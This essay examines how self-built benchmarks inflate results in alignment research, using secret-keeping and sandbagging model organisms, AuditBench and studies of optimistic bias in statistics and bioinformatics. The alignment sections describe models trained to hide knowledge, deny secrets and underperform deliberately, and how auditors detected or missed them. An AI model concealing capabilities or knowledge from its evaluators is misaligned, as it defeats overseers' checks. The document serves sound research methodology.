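# Self-built and independently built stress tests in alignment research

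## What a stress-test benchmark is and what makes one independent

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and how to notice when they do not. A good part of its evidence comes from stress-test benchmarks. These are small tests that researchers build to provoke one specific failure, such as lying or pursuing a hidden goal, and use to score a method for catching or fixing it. A benchmark is self-built if the people who propose the method also design the test, and independently built if the designers had no part in the method and have no stake in its score. Designing a test involves many choices with more than one defensible option, which methodologists call researcher degrees of freedom, and each choice can change the score even if nobody means to cheat.

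Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained language models to know a fact, act on it and deny knowing it. In one of their three settings, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about health, lifestyle and similar topics, with answers that always assume the user is of one gender, and on further samples that taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. The team then assembled techniques for extracting the fact. In the most effective group, called prefilling, the researcher writes the opening words of a reply, such as "My secret is:", for the model to continue, and a smaller language model guesses the secret from the output. The guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time in two settings, including the gender one, but far less often in the third, where the model conceals a single word.

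One team of seven chose the secrets, trained the models, adapted the techniques, wrote the prompts and decided how to score the guesses. This is not improper, and the team published its models and code for others to use. But the 90% result covers only these techniques on these models, so a reader cannot tell from it how well the techniques would work on a model that someone else had trained to keep a secret.

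### Why researchers manufacture the failures

The obvious alternative, collecting real cases of models lying or hiding goals, is difficult because scoring a detector requires knowing which cases are deceptive. The answers a benchmark treats as correct are its ground truth. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples of deception that anyone can label confidently. They thought it quite possible that models at the time never deceived strategically in natural settings, meaning that they never tried to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

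An apparent lie can often be read another way. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which counts as dishonest under MASK's rules. But its reply also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze, so the model seems more likely to have been writing fiction than deceiving its user.

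Researchers get around the shortage by building model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to show a known failure so that they can test methods on them. Ground truth then comes from the training recipe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to sandbag, meaning to conceal their true capabilities during an evaluation. The models were trained to do badly unless a password appeared in the input, which let the researchers check the label. A model qualified as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on at least one task by ten percentage points or more and the difference was statistically significant at 100 samples.

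Smith and colleagues doubt that training solves the labelling problem for deception. A password-locked model may be acting on reflex, without any belief or aim, and a model taught a false belief may hold it only in some contexts. A researcher who replied to Google DeepMind's summary of the paper was more hopeful. The researcher argued that, for many factual statements, one can measure whether a model believes them. A lie in the narrow sense (a statement the model itself takes to be false) can then be labelled reliably even when the motive is unclear. Either way, the difficulty of labelling affects independently built tests as much as self-built ones.

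These benchmarks are small because, when a method has to judge whole models, somebody has to train and check a model for every test case. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that earlier work on finding hidden behaviours offered "only a handful" of target models. Their benchmark has 56, covering 14 behaviours. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, then used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing to it. Implanting a behaviour took 6,000 conversations one way and 40,000 synthetic documents the other. In the sandbagging study, Taylor and colleagues used five models in a trial run and five in the final game, so one changed verdict in the final game moves the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points. They say that ten models and one team of testers cannot support quantitative detection rates.

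### How to read the scores

A score means little without a baseline, the simple or existing method against which researchers compare a new one. Cywiński and colleagues used the same guesser as their baseline but gave it only an ordinary question and the model's answer. A baseline can even be a method designed to do no better than chance, which Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, liken to the placebo in a drug trial.

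Take an invented lie detector and 200 statements, of which 20 are lies.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lies (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Honest statements (180) | 18 | 162 |

The detector catches 15 of 20 lies, a true positive rate of 0.75. It correctly passes 162 of 180 honest statements, a true negative rate of 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, here 0.825, where chance is 0.5. Plain accuracy is misleading here because the detector gets 177 out of 200, or 0.885, while a detector that never raises an alarm gets 180 out of 200, or 0.90, even though its balanced accuracy is only 0.5.

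AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly drawn lie a higher score than a randomly drawn honest statement, with ties counting half. Chance is again 0.5. If the detector in the table has only two outputs, alarm and no alarm, the lie scores higher with probability 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, and the two tie with probability 0.30. The AUROC is then 0.675 + 0.15 = 0.825, the same as the balanced accuracy.

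Most detectors give graded scores, so their AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a detector scores every lie 0.3 and every honest statement 0.1, and flags statements that score at least 0.5. Its ranking is perfect, so its AUROC is 1.0, but it flags nothing, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. This matters when a method is used on someone else's test, because a threshold its developers set on their own data can fail there even if the method still ranks lies above honest statements.

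### Held out, blind, and built by someone else

Three properties of a test bear on whether its result is trustworthy, and they can vary separately, though people tend to conflate them. A test is held out if nobody used its material while developing the method, blind if the people applying the method do not know the answers (and often not the content either), and independently built if its designers had no part in the method. Computational biologists already treat some of these as separate conditions. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, a study of what predicts accurate software, included only comparisons whose authors had generally not helped to develop the tools, and separately required that the test data be independent of the data used to train the tools.

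The secret-keeping models are a test that is both held out and self-built. Cywiński and colleagues tuned their techniques on a separate validation set and kept the evaluation prompts apart from it and from the training data. That guards against techniques that merely suit particular prompts, but not against techniques that benefit from a quirk in the models, since every fresh prompt goes to the same models. The models in an earlier draft had such a quirk because the team had trained two kinds of them on secret-related data alone, without mixing in unrelated chat. The secrets left biased patterns in the models' internal activations, and for the models that conceal a word, this made techniques that read those activations "unrealistically effective", as a footnote in the later version puts it. For that version, the team trained these models on ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related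 data.

A benchmark can also be only partly held out. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models, spanning six behaviours, for developing their auditing tools. But their published counts for two of those behaviours include runs on the development models. For each behaviour, the counts come to 64 runs per tool, or 16 on each of the four models with that behaviour.

The sandbagging study was blind but in-house. A red team of three or four people trained the five models used in the final game, two of which were sandbaggers. A blue team of the same size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, without access to the training data or the red team's plans. It classified one of the five models correctly, and the one model it was confident enough to recommend for deployment was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two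 of the five correctly. After learning the answers, the authors tried further techniques, some of which looked promising, but they warn that success with the answers known is weak evidence that the blue team could have won.

Both teams were still playing a game that one project had designed. Its rules barred the red team from training models specifically to defeat detectors that read internal activations, a concession that an outside designer might not have made. But in-house knowledge made the test harder in another respect. The red team had earlier seen deception detectors raise false alarms on text full of double negatives, so it trained one harmless model and one sandbagger to write that way.

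The reverse is also common, where outsiders built the benchmark but it is neither blind nor held out. AuditBench is a third-party testbed for any team unconnected with the group that built it, which released the models, data and scoring code for others to test their methods on. A team can run its tool on AuditBench, study the failures, change the tool and run it again, keeping whatever raises the score, a practice researchers call hill-climbing. The final score then depends in part on how long the team spent doing this, even though outsiders built the test. A contest can avoid this problem if its organisers come from outside the team and keep the final test private.

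Blinding can extend to the people who run a comparison. Boulesteix and colleagues propose labelling the competing methods A, B and C, so that whoever decides whether to check a surprisingly bad result for bugs does not know whose method produced it.

### Degrees of independence

A stress test is least independent when authors test their own method on their own benchmark. It is slightly more independent when the test comes from colleagues or from a paper with overlapping authors. AuditBench's test of the prefilling techniques belongs to this second group, because Rowan Wang, Arthur Conmy and Samuel Marks co-wrote both papers. The overlap did not make the test lenient, since AuditBench's automated auditor succeeded about 35% of the time with plain prefilling, the same as without it. This is probably partly because the AuditBench team had trained its models to resist prefilled openings, among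 other attacks.

The next arrangement is to include outside co-authors. The sandbagging paper had co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. Outside co-authors can object to a lopsided design before any results exist, but they also share in the paper's success. Boulesteix and colleagues mention a stronger arrangement, in which experts in two curve-fitting techniques, splines and fractional polynomials, compare the techniques together, because the two groups have opposing stakes in the result.

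An outside group with a competing method has no reason to make the older one look good and some reason to make it look bad. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, describe how this bias arises even among honest researchers, who tend to accept a bad result for a rival's method but look for a programming error when their own does badly. They surveyed 55 papers that compared classification methods on real data. None of the 43 that introduced a new method concluded that it was worse than existing ones, while five of the 12 that only compared existing methods named no clear winner. A good score for an old method in a rival's paper therefore deserves more trust than a poor one.

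The most independent benchmarks come from outside groups with no method of their own among those compared. Bioinformaticians call the result a "benchmark-only paper", according to *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics*. The 2013 plea sets three conditions for calling a comparison neutral: the comparison is the main point of the article, the authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose data, methods and criteria in a rational way. The 2017 paper specifies that neutral authors should also be about equally experienced with every method, at least as a group. Disinterested outsiders most easily fail this condition, because a group that has never used a technique may set it up badly and report the resulting poor performance as a weakness of the technique. Inviting the inventors to run their technique themselves solves this problem but lets an interested party back in.

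### What a self-built test can show

A self-built test can show that a method works somewhere, which is a real finding because many ideas work nowhere. *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (2022) describes a scale for such evidence, modelled on drug trials. Phase I covers reasoning and proofs, phase II covers evidence from a narrow target setting, and phase III covers evidence from a wider range of settings. By the end of phase IV, researchers understand a method well enough to know when to prefer it and when not to. A success on the authors' own benchmark normally belongs to phase II. A failure there can be more informative, because the authors had every opportunity to avoid it. The blue team's defeat, for example, casts doubt on the detection techniques it relied on, even with so few models.

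Researchers often have to build the test themselves. Cywiński and colleagues describe their secret-keepers as a new class of model organism, so nobody else could have had a benchmark ready for them. Researchers also need quick, convenient tests during development. Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to run their full evaluation for every design decision, so they tuned their tools against quicker stand-ins on the development models. Boulesteix and colleagues accept this practice. They ask the inventors of a method for a convincing illustration that it is promising, and would leave the neutral comparison to other teams.

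## How designing a method and its test together inflates the result

A team that designs both a method and its test can adjust either one until the two fit. The table shows the main choices such a team can make, for a hypothetical lie detector that reads a model's internal activations. A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and decides whether it was a lie.

| Choice | Defensible options | How the choice can favour the detector |
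|---|---|---|
| Failure to provoke | Lies on instruction, or lies in pursuit of a goal | Lies on instruction may leave a clearer trace in the activations |
| Base model | Any of several open models | The trace may be clear in one model and faint in another |
| Training of the model organism | Deceptive examples alone, or a mix with ordinary chat | Narrow training can leave patterns that give the lies away |
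| Filtering of examples | Keep every reply, or drop the ambiguous ones | Ambiguous replies tend to be the hardest to classify |
| Metric | AUROC, or balanced accuracy | AUROC ignores a badly placed threshold |
| Threshold | Keep the old one, or refit it to the new data | Refitting rescues a detector whose scores have shifted |
| Judge prompt | A narrow definition of lying, or a broad one | One definition may match what the detector picks up |
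| Baselines | Default settings, or as much tuning as the new method had | A weak baseline makes the detector's lead look larger |
| When to stop | After a fixed number of runs, or once the result looks settled | People question a good result less than a bad one |

The early secret-keeping models are a real example of the narrow training in the table.

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, list similar choices for statisticians who compare methods on simulated data. Like alignment researchers, these statisticians create the cases they test on. They can rerun a simulation under new conditions with almost no effort, which gives them more flexibility than researchers who have to collect their data. Training a new model organism takes more effort, but a team can change a filter, a threshold or a judge prompt in minutes.

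Pawel and colleagues do not object to most of these changes, because varying the conditions and criteria is part of finding out how a method works. The changes mostly become a problem when researchers report only the versions that gave the results they hoped for.

### Bias without bad faith

Psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) asked how often researchers who took some common liberties would find a significant result when no real effect existed. They simulated 15,000 samples for each scenario, starting from two groups of 20 observations with no real difference between them.

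A researcher who could choose between two correlated outcome measures, or average them, got at least one significant result in 9.5% of samples. Adding ten observations per group whenever the first test was not significant gave 7.7%. Being able to control for gender gave 11.7%, and running three conditions and then reporting any two or all three gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four options got a significant result in 60.7% of samples.

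Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, which appeared to show that students became almost a year and a half younger after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles (p = 0.040). Every statement in the short report was true, but it left out a third group who had heard a different song, and it did not mention that the team had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also did not disclose that the effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

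"False-Positive Psychology" argues that researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result because they want such a result and the right analysis is ambiguous. In about 30 psychology articles, it found researchers discarding reaction times as too slow at cut-offs that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can sincerely believe in whichever one gives the better result.

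Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem as one who tries several, if different data would have led to a different analysis. One of their examples is a study which reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers replied that they had set out to test that hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But an effect for red alone or for pink alone would have fitted the theory just as well. The researchers could also have chosen different days. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all the others, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25.

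The same thing can easily happen with a stress test. Suppose a team reads through its lie detector's mistakes, notices that in several of them the model was joking, and removes jokes from the benchmark. This is sensible, since a joke is not a lie. But if the detector had handled the jokes correctly, the team would not have looked for them, and they would have stayed in. The team has raised the score even though it ran only one analysis and had a good reason for every step.

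### Two methods that should not have won

Two groups of statisticians have deliberately made an unimpressive method look good to show how easily it can be done. Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, tried to improve the classification of patients from their gene activity by using existing knowledge about which genes work together. The idea was plausible but did not reduce the error rate. The team had four data sets, 12 ways of selecting genes, several rival methods and ten variants of its own method. By choosing among these, it could make the new method appear superior, and the choice of variant mattered most. Jelizarow and colleagues remark that papers usually leave out the discarded variants, even though researchers often assessed them by the same procedure as the variant they published.

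Pawel and colleagues went further and invented a method from which they expected no benefit. The method, AINET, modifies the elastic net, an established regression technique. They first publicly posted a plan for the comparison. Under that plan, AINET performed almost identically to the ordinary elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression.

They then made three changes. First, they altered how they generated the data, so that few variables mattered and one of the effects was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when data were scarce, but it was still hardly better than the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the conditions with scarce data. They could justify each change, for example by saying that the remaining comparison already included less flexible, equally flexible and more flexible methods, and that journals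 want concise results. After the third change, AINET looked like an improvement on well-established methods.

When an alignment team retrains its model organism, it changes how the data arise. Both demonstrations were deliberate, however, so they show that the choices can produce a false success but not how often this happens in honest work.

### A worked example

A simple model helps to separate the kinds of error involved:

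score = general quality + method-benchmark interaction + sampling noise

General quality is the method's average score over all the benchmarks that someone might reasonably build for the same failure. The method-benchmark interaction is the part of the score due to how well this method suits this particular benchmark. Sampling noise comes from the particular items in the test. The model treats a benchmark as one draw from a population of possible benchmarks. Similarly, in *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) treat real data sets as a sample from a population of data sets, and ask whether the sample is representative and how it was selected. In a self-built test, the people who invented the method also select the benchmark.

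As a hypothetical example, suppose a method's true success rate is 50% and the team tests it on 200 items. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose the team tries ten equally good variants of the method. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant looks about 5.4 points better than it is. If the variants make many of the same mistakes, the inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, it is about 3.8 points.

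Next, suppose that the interaction has a standard deviation of 8 points across possible benchmarks. The team drafts six benchmarks, perhaps with different base models and training recipes, and keeps the one that best suits its method. The highest of six draws is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so this selection adds about 10 points. Even a team that finishes only one benchmark makes a similar selection when it abandons a model organism because the method finds nothing there, or rewrites the prompts until the method starts to work.

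| Test | Expected score | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own result (best of six drafts, best of ten variants) | about 65% | Noise and interaction |
| Fresh items from the same benchmark | about 60% | Interaction |
| A benchmark chosen without regard to the method | 50% | None on average |

Using new questions removes the 5.4 points because the winning variant's luck does not carry over to them. The other 10 points remain because the models and scoring rules stay the same. A blind test on this benchmark would also give about 60%, because the team has already picked it.

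A larger test does not help either. With 20,000 items the standard error would fall to about a third of a point, but the team would have a very precise estimate of the wrong number, because a standard error calculated from the items does not measure how the score would change on another benchmark.

Only a benchmark chosen without regard to the method gives a new random draw of the interaction between the two. Results on such benchmarks are right on average, but any single one can be far off. Interaction and noise together have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, so about a third of such tests would give a score below 41% or above 59%. The method would reach its original 65% on roughly one in 25. A single outside result, good or poor, is therefore weak evidence that a method works generally or is useless. Averaging over four independent benchmarks would halve the standard deviation.

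Choosing a benchmark without regard to the method matters more than who built it. A team that tries its method on six public benchmarks and reports only the best result gains the same 10 points as a team that picks among six drafts of its own. Repeatedly tuning a method to an outsider's benchmark also raises the interaction, and repeated feedback from a leaderboard can do so even when the items stay secret. An opponent can lower the score by looking for tests on which the method does badly, and choosing the worst-suited of six benchmarks would take about 10 points off. Defences reported as strong by their developers have often done worse when others chose the attacks.

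The model leaves out the difficulty of the benchmark, which raises or lowers all methods' scores alike. Comparing the method with a baseline cancels the effect of difficulty but not the interaction. If the baseline in the example is exactly as good as the new method, but nobody has selected anything in its favour, it scores 50% on average while the new method scores 65%. The team then reports a 15-point lead even though the two methods are equally good. Weak tuning of the baseline would widen the gap. Boulesteix and colleagues note that authors may unintentionally put rival methods at a disadvantage by giving them poor settings or using a variant that experts know to be inferior.

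The size of the interaction in practice has to be measured. One way to do this is cross-design validation, in which researchers retest each method on the study design from another method's paper.

### How far rankings can move

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such choices affect a ranking of methods. It re-analyzed an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, which used 18 data sets of clinical and molecular measurements. The comparison was meant to be neutral, and two of its authors also worked on the re-analysis.

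They varied four choices. The nine options for data sets were all 18 or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients or those with few. They measured performance with either the integrated Brier score, which takes into account whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, or the C-index, which, like AUROC, measures only whether the method ranks patients correctly. They used four ways of filling the gaps when methods failed to produce a result, and four ways of combining results across data sets, such as taking the mean or median, or counting how often each method came first. This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each with its own ranking.

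Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of the 288 rankings, and another four ranked as high as second. The remaining method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, ranked as high as third even though it ignores all differences between patients. Ten methods came last, or tied for last, in at least one ranking. Some rankings were easier to obtain than others, though. A method that used only the clinical measurements finished first or second in about half of the rankings.

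Only someone setting out to cheat would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more realistic researcher, who has a favourite method and starts from the original study's settings. This researcher changes one setting at a time to whichever option is best for the favourite, beginning with the least conspicuous setting, which is how to fill in missing values. Eight of the 13 methods reached the best rank that any combination could give them, and three more finished one place below their best. Eleven of the methods needed at most two changes.

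The performance measure and the data sets made the most difference. The rankings varied more when the team used smaller random subsets of the 18 data sets. This is a concern for stress tests in alignment, which often rely on a handful of model organisms.

The paper acknowledges that many of the 13 methods performed almost equally well, so a small change in score could move a method several places, and it warns against generalising from one example. The original comparison was not promoting a new method, so the re-analysis shows how much room there was for bias rather than any actual bias. The inventor of a method has even more room, because they can also change the method and create new test data, which the re-analysis did not do.

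### What preregistration can and cannot fix

Preregistration means writing down a study's design and planned analysis, and depositing a time-stamped copy, before seeing the results. For a stress test, the plan would specify the models, the filtering rules, the metric and threshold, the judge prompt, the baselines and how much tuning each will get, and when testing will stop.

Preregistration works best against changes that leave no trace in the finished paper. A reviewer can notice that an obvious baseline is missing and ask for it. But as Pawel and colleagues point out, a reviewer cannot know that a team switched metrics without an earlier plan to compare against. Preregistration also answers Gelman and Loken's objection, because the plan specifies what the team would have done if the data had come out differently.

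Preregistration's main weakness is that researchers can run a study, adjust it until they like the result, and only then write the plan. This is easy in simulation studies, where the data come from a computer, and in many stress tests, which a team can also rerun privately. Pawel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the benefits of preregistration in other fields will carry over to simulation studies, but they still recommend it for transparency.

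Even an honest plan may be registered too late to prevent the inflation. If the team in the worked example registers its plan after choosing the draft benchmark that best suits its method, the method will still score about 60% on fresh items, because the plan prevents further selection but includes the favourable benchmark.

Fixing everything in advance also has a drawback. Gelman and Loken say preregistration would hardly be possible for most of their own projects, because they could not have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. Where new data are easy to get, they suggest exploring freely first and then running a preregistered replication. They cite a team of psychologists who found a large, significant effect and repeated the study with a new sample before publishing. The team estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect,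 but the result was not significant (p = 0.59). An alignment team could do the same by developing its method on one set of model organisms and preregistering a single final run on another.

Simmons and colleagues favor disclosure instead. They would require authors to list every variable they collected and every condition they ran, including the failed ones, and to report results with and without any exclusions. The equivalent for a stress test would be a list of every model organism the team trained, every metric it computed and every baseline it ran. Simmons and colleagues think releasing the data is not enough, partly because readers should not have to redo the analysis to find a problem, and partly because authors who can leave a condition out of the paper can also leave it out of the data. Similarly, publishing the final models and code does not show the drafts a team discarded. But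 disclosure cannot reveal failed experiments that never appeared in any paper.

Preregistration can reduce the interaction only if the plan covers how the team chooses its benchmarks. The survival comparison used every cancer data set in a public archive that met stated criteria, including having five types of molecular data and more than 100 samples. An alignment team could likewise commit to testing its method on every public benchmark that meets criteria it sets in advance, and to reporting all the scores.

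## Four biology methods retested on each other's study designs

Computational biologists have measured how well methods perform when people other than their inventors test them. Their field suits this because it can produce dozens of methods for one task, and a paper that introduces a method usually compares it with several others. The same two methods are therefore compared repeatedly, by authors with different interests in the outcome.

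### The self-assessment trap

In *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a Simply Statistics blogger describes a genomics conference where several speakers presented programs for aligning short stretches of DNA. In every results table, the speaker's own program ranked first and an existing program, Bowtie, ranked second. The blogger could conclude only that Bowtie was the best, since each speaker had adjusted the test to suit their own program. Boulesteix and colleagues agree that when a paper introduces a new method, its comparisons among the older methods are largely free of this bias. But they warn that authors give the older methods less attention, which may make those methods look worse than they are.

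Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) point out in *The self-assessment trap* that journals and referees require researchers to compare a new method with others, which forces the researchers to be "judge, jury and executioner". They write that, as a result, the researchers' own method comes out best in an unreasonably large share of cases.

Only roughly a third of the 43 new-method papers that Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed claimed that the new method was better in general. Another third claimed similar accuracy plus some other advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed only similar accuracy.

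Some of the pattern could arise without any team adjusting its test. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One sees an improvement by chance, another tunes the method until an improvement appears, and both publish, so the literature contains two successes and no failures.

New methods should beat old ones if a field is making progress, so counting their wins cannot show how much of their advantage is false. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) therefore compared the same pairs of methods across papers. The methods clean up raw data from a chip that measures methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, at about 450,000 places in the genome. For each pair, they recorded which method did better in the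 paper that introduced the newer one, and which did better in later papers whose authors had developed neither. Later papers that introduced a third method were eligible, since their authors had no obvious stake in how the other two ranked.

| Share of comparisons won by the newer method | In the paper introducing it | In later, neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each paper once | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
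| Counting each substudy within a paper | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Ties count as half a win. If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win about half of the neutral comparisons. They won 64%, which suggests some real progress, though much less than the papers introducing them reported. The gap is smaller for substudies because authors do report particular conditions in which their method loses.

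Buchka and colleagues present the survey as an illustration. They did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were introducing a method. They also ignored the size of each win, and they could not calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons depend on one another.

### Swapping the study designs

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) investigated where such gaps come from. They took two methods for the same task, reproduced the results in each paper, and then tested each method on the other paper's design. A design consists of the data sets, the competing methods with their settings, and the evaluation criteria.

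| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Design by A's team | Published result | New test |
| Design by B's team | New test | Published result |

Nießl and colleagues had developed none of the methods, and they kept most of their own preferences out of the test by borrowing the existing study designs instead of building a new one. When method A is tested on the design from method B's study, it competes only with the methods that B's team had compared B with, not with B itself. If B's team had set up those methods badly, A would have benefited too.

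The experiment covered two tasks, with two methods for each. A paper qualified only if its authors had published working R code that reproduced its results. Most candidates failed this condition, so Nießl and colleagues stopped once they had two papers per task. They did not ask anyone for missing code, because the selection would have depended on who was willing to reply. The four papers are therefore unusually open, and all four main conclusions held up when Nießl and colleagues reran the code. They then fixed the settings for the new tests before looking at any results.

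The first task was to divide cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular measurement. Nobody knows the true subtypes, so researchers check whether the groups differ in something that matters, such as how long the patients survive. The PINSPlus team used 34 data sets, each for a different cancer type, and counted those in which survival differed significantly between the groups. The NEMO team used ten data sets from the same public archive and compared survival as well as up to six clinical variables, such as age at diagnosis and whether the cancer had spread.

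The second task was to find genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. Both teams mainly used simulated data, where the right answer is known, and scored methods by AUROC. The SFMEB team simulated 15 settings and the MBCdeg team 24. Before seeing any results, Nießl and colleagues chose to focus on MBCdeg2, one of two versions of MBCdeg.

| Method | On its own team's design | On the other team's design |
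|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | First of four, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 data sets | Between fourth and next to last of eight, depending on the criterion |
| NEMO | First on the number of data sets with significant survival differences, with 6 of 10 | First of four, with 16 of 34 |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg2 | Good in most settings where at most 45% of genes differ, with failures in some others | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

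Three of the four methods did worse on the other team's design. The exception, NEMO, still found far fewer significant differences than PINSPlus on the PINSPlus team's data, but it found more than the best of the three other methods there, which found 12.

### What changed the results

Nießl and colleagues also swapped the data sets, the competitors and the criteria separately, giving eight combinations for the cancer task. PINSPlus came first on survival in every combination that used its own team's data, and near the bottom in those that used the NEMO team's data. The difference surprised Nießl and colleagues, because both teams had taken the same types of measurement from the same archive.

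Nießl and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to pre-processing, the steps that turn raw measurements into a data set ready for analysis. The cancer types don't explain it, because all ten in the NEMO team's study were also among the PINSPlus team's 34, and PINSPlus had produced significant differences for nine of those ten on its own team's version of the data. For breast cancer, for example, the two versions have almost the same number of patients (622 and 621), but the PINSPlus team kept 363,763 methylation measurements per patient, while the NEMO team kept only the 5,000 that varied most. For one type of lung cancer, one version has 110 patients and the other has 341. The teams had probably also downloaded different releases of the data.

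How the teams calculated significance mattered less. The PINSPlus team used a standard approximation, while the NEMO team repeatedly shuffled the patients between groups to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. The NEMO team had found that the approximation gives too many false positives, and in the experiment it generally gave smaller p-values. But switching methods did not change PINSPlus's rank.

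NEMO came first or second on every criterion in six of the eight combinations, but it did considerably worse on two criteria when Nießl and colleagues changed only the data sets. The choice of data therefore affected its performance, even though it did well on the complete PINSPlus design.

The experiment also shows that two papers' results may not be comparable even when both use the same baseline. Both cancer teams compared their method with an established one called SNF, but one team capped SNF at five patient groups and the other at 15, and several other settings differed. SNF's results varied considerably between the two set-ups, though neither set-up was consistently better.

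In the gene-expression task, too, the data had the largest effect, while changing the competitors made little difference. SFMEB's median AUROC was about 0.65 in each of the MBCdeg team's 24 settings, below the lowest median it reached on its own team's design, which was 0.72. Its rank depended mostly on how well its competitors did. They beat it in most settings but did badly in a few where a large share of the genes differed between groups and most of those were more active in the same group. SFMEB clearly won five such settings.

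MBCdeg2 sorts genes into clusters and then must identify the cluster of genes that do not differ. When it picks the wrong one, its AUROC drops sharply. Its developers had reported this failure, with AUROCs often below 0.25 in some settings where at least 55% of the genes differed. The same failure seems to have occurred on the SFMEB team's data in four settings, all with at least 60% of genes differing. So part of MBCdeg2's poor result came from a weakness its developers had already described, in a test that happened to include more of the difficult cases.

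The SFMEB team made a mistake that benefited only SFMEB's competitors. The team calculated AUROC with a software function that, by default, selects whether high or low scores indicate a positive case. When the function selects the wrong direction, it reports one minus the correct value, so a method that ranks genes worse than chance appears to do better than chance. When Nießl and colleagues corrected the error, SFMEB's lead on its own team's study design grew.

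### Three explanations for a drop

A method's performance may drop because its inventors were partial and fitted the study to the method, or the method to the study. Nießl and colleagues do not assume that any of the four teams did this, though they cannot rule it out. They consider it especially unlikely for NEMO, because its team reused the design of a benchmark it had published earlier and only added NEMO's results. NEMO was also the method that held up, as expected if freedom to choose the design causes the inflation, but a single case is weak evidence. MBCdeg is a partial counterexample. Other researchers had developed its main algorithm for a different task, so nobody could have fitted that part to the MBCdeg team's study, yet MBCdeg still did worse elsewhere.

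Inventors face pressure to report success. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, quotes a later preprint in which MBCdeg's developers acknowledged that they had claimed high performance like everyone else, because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". The published version of the preprint omits the remark. Sauer, who ran the cross-design experiment under the name Nießl, says such acknowledgements are rare.

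Another explanation is that outsiders may use a method less skilfully than its inventors. Nießl and colleagues mostly kept each method's original settings, but the inventors might have adjusted them for new data. The PINSPlus team, for example, might have put the NEMO team's measurements on a common scale before running PINSPlus. Nießl and colleagues did try other values of MBCdeg2's main setting in several of the simulations, but the results did not improve. However, most of the SFMEB team's simulations contain genes that are active in only one of the two groups, and MBCdeg2's developers had given no advice for such genes.

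A method may also do worse because the new test falls outside its intended field of use. The PINSPlus team had judged its method only on survival, so it may be unfair to judge it on other clinical variables. The SFMEB team's tests included experiments with only one sample per group, and the MBCdeg team never said whether its method suits those. A test within the intended field can also fail to test a method's strengths. SFMEB does not need normalisation, an adjustment that most other methods depend on and that can distort the results if it goes wrong. The SFMEB team included settings where it is likely to go wrong, but the MBCdeg team's settings gave SFMEB no such advantage.

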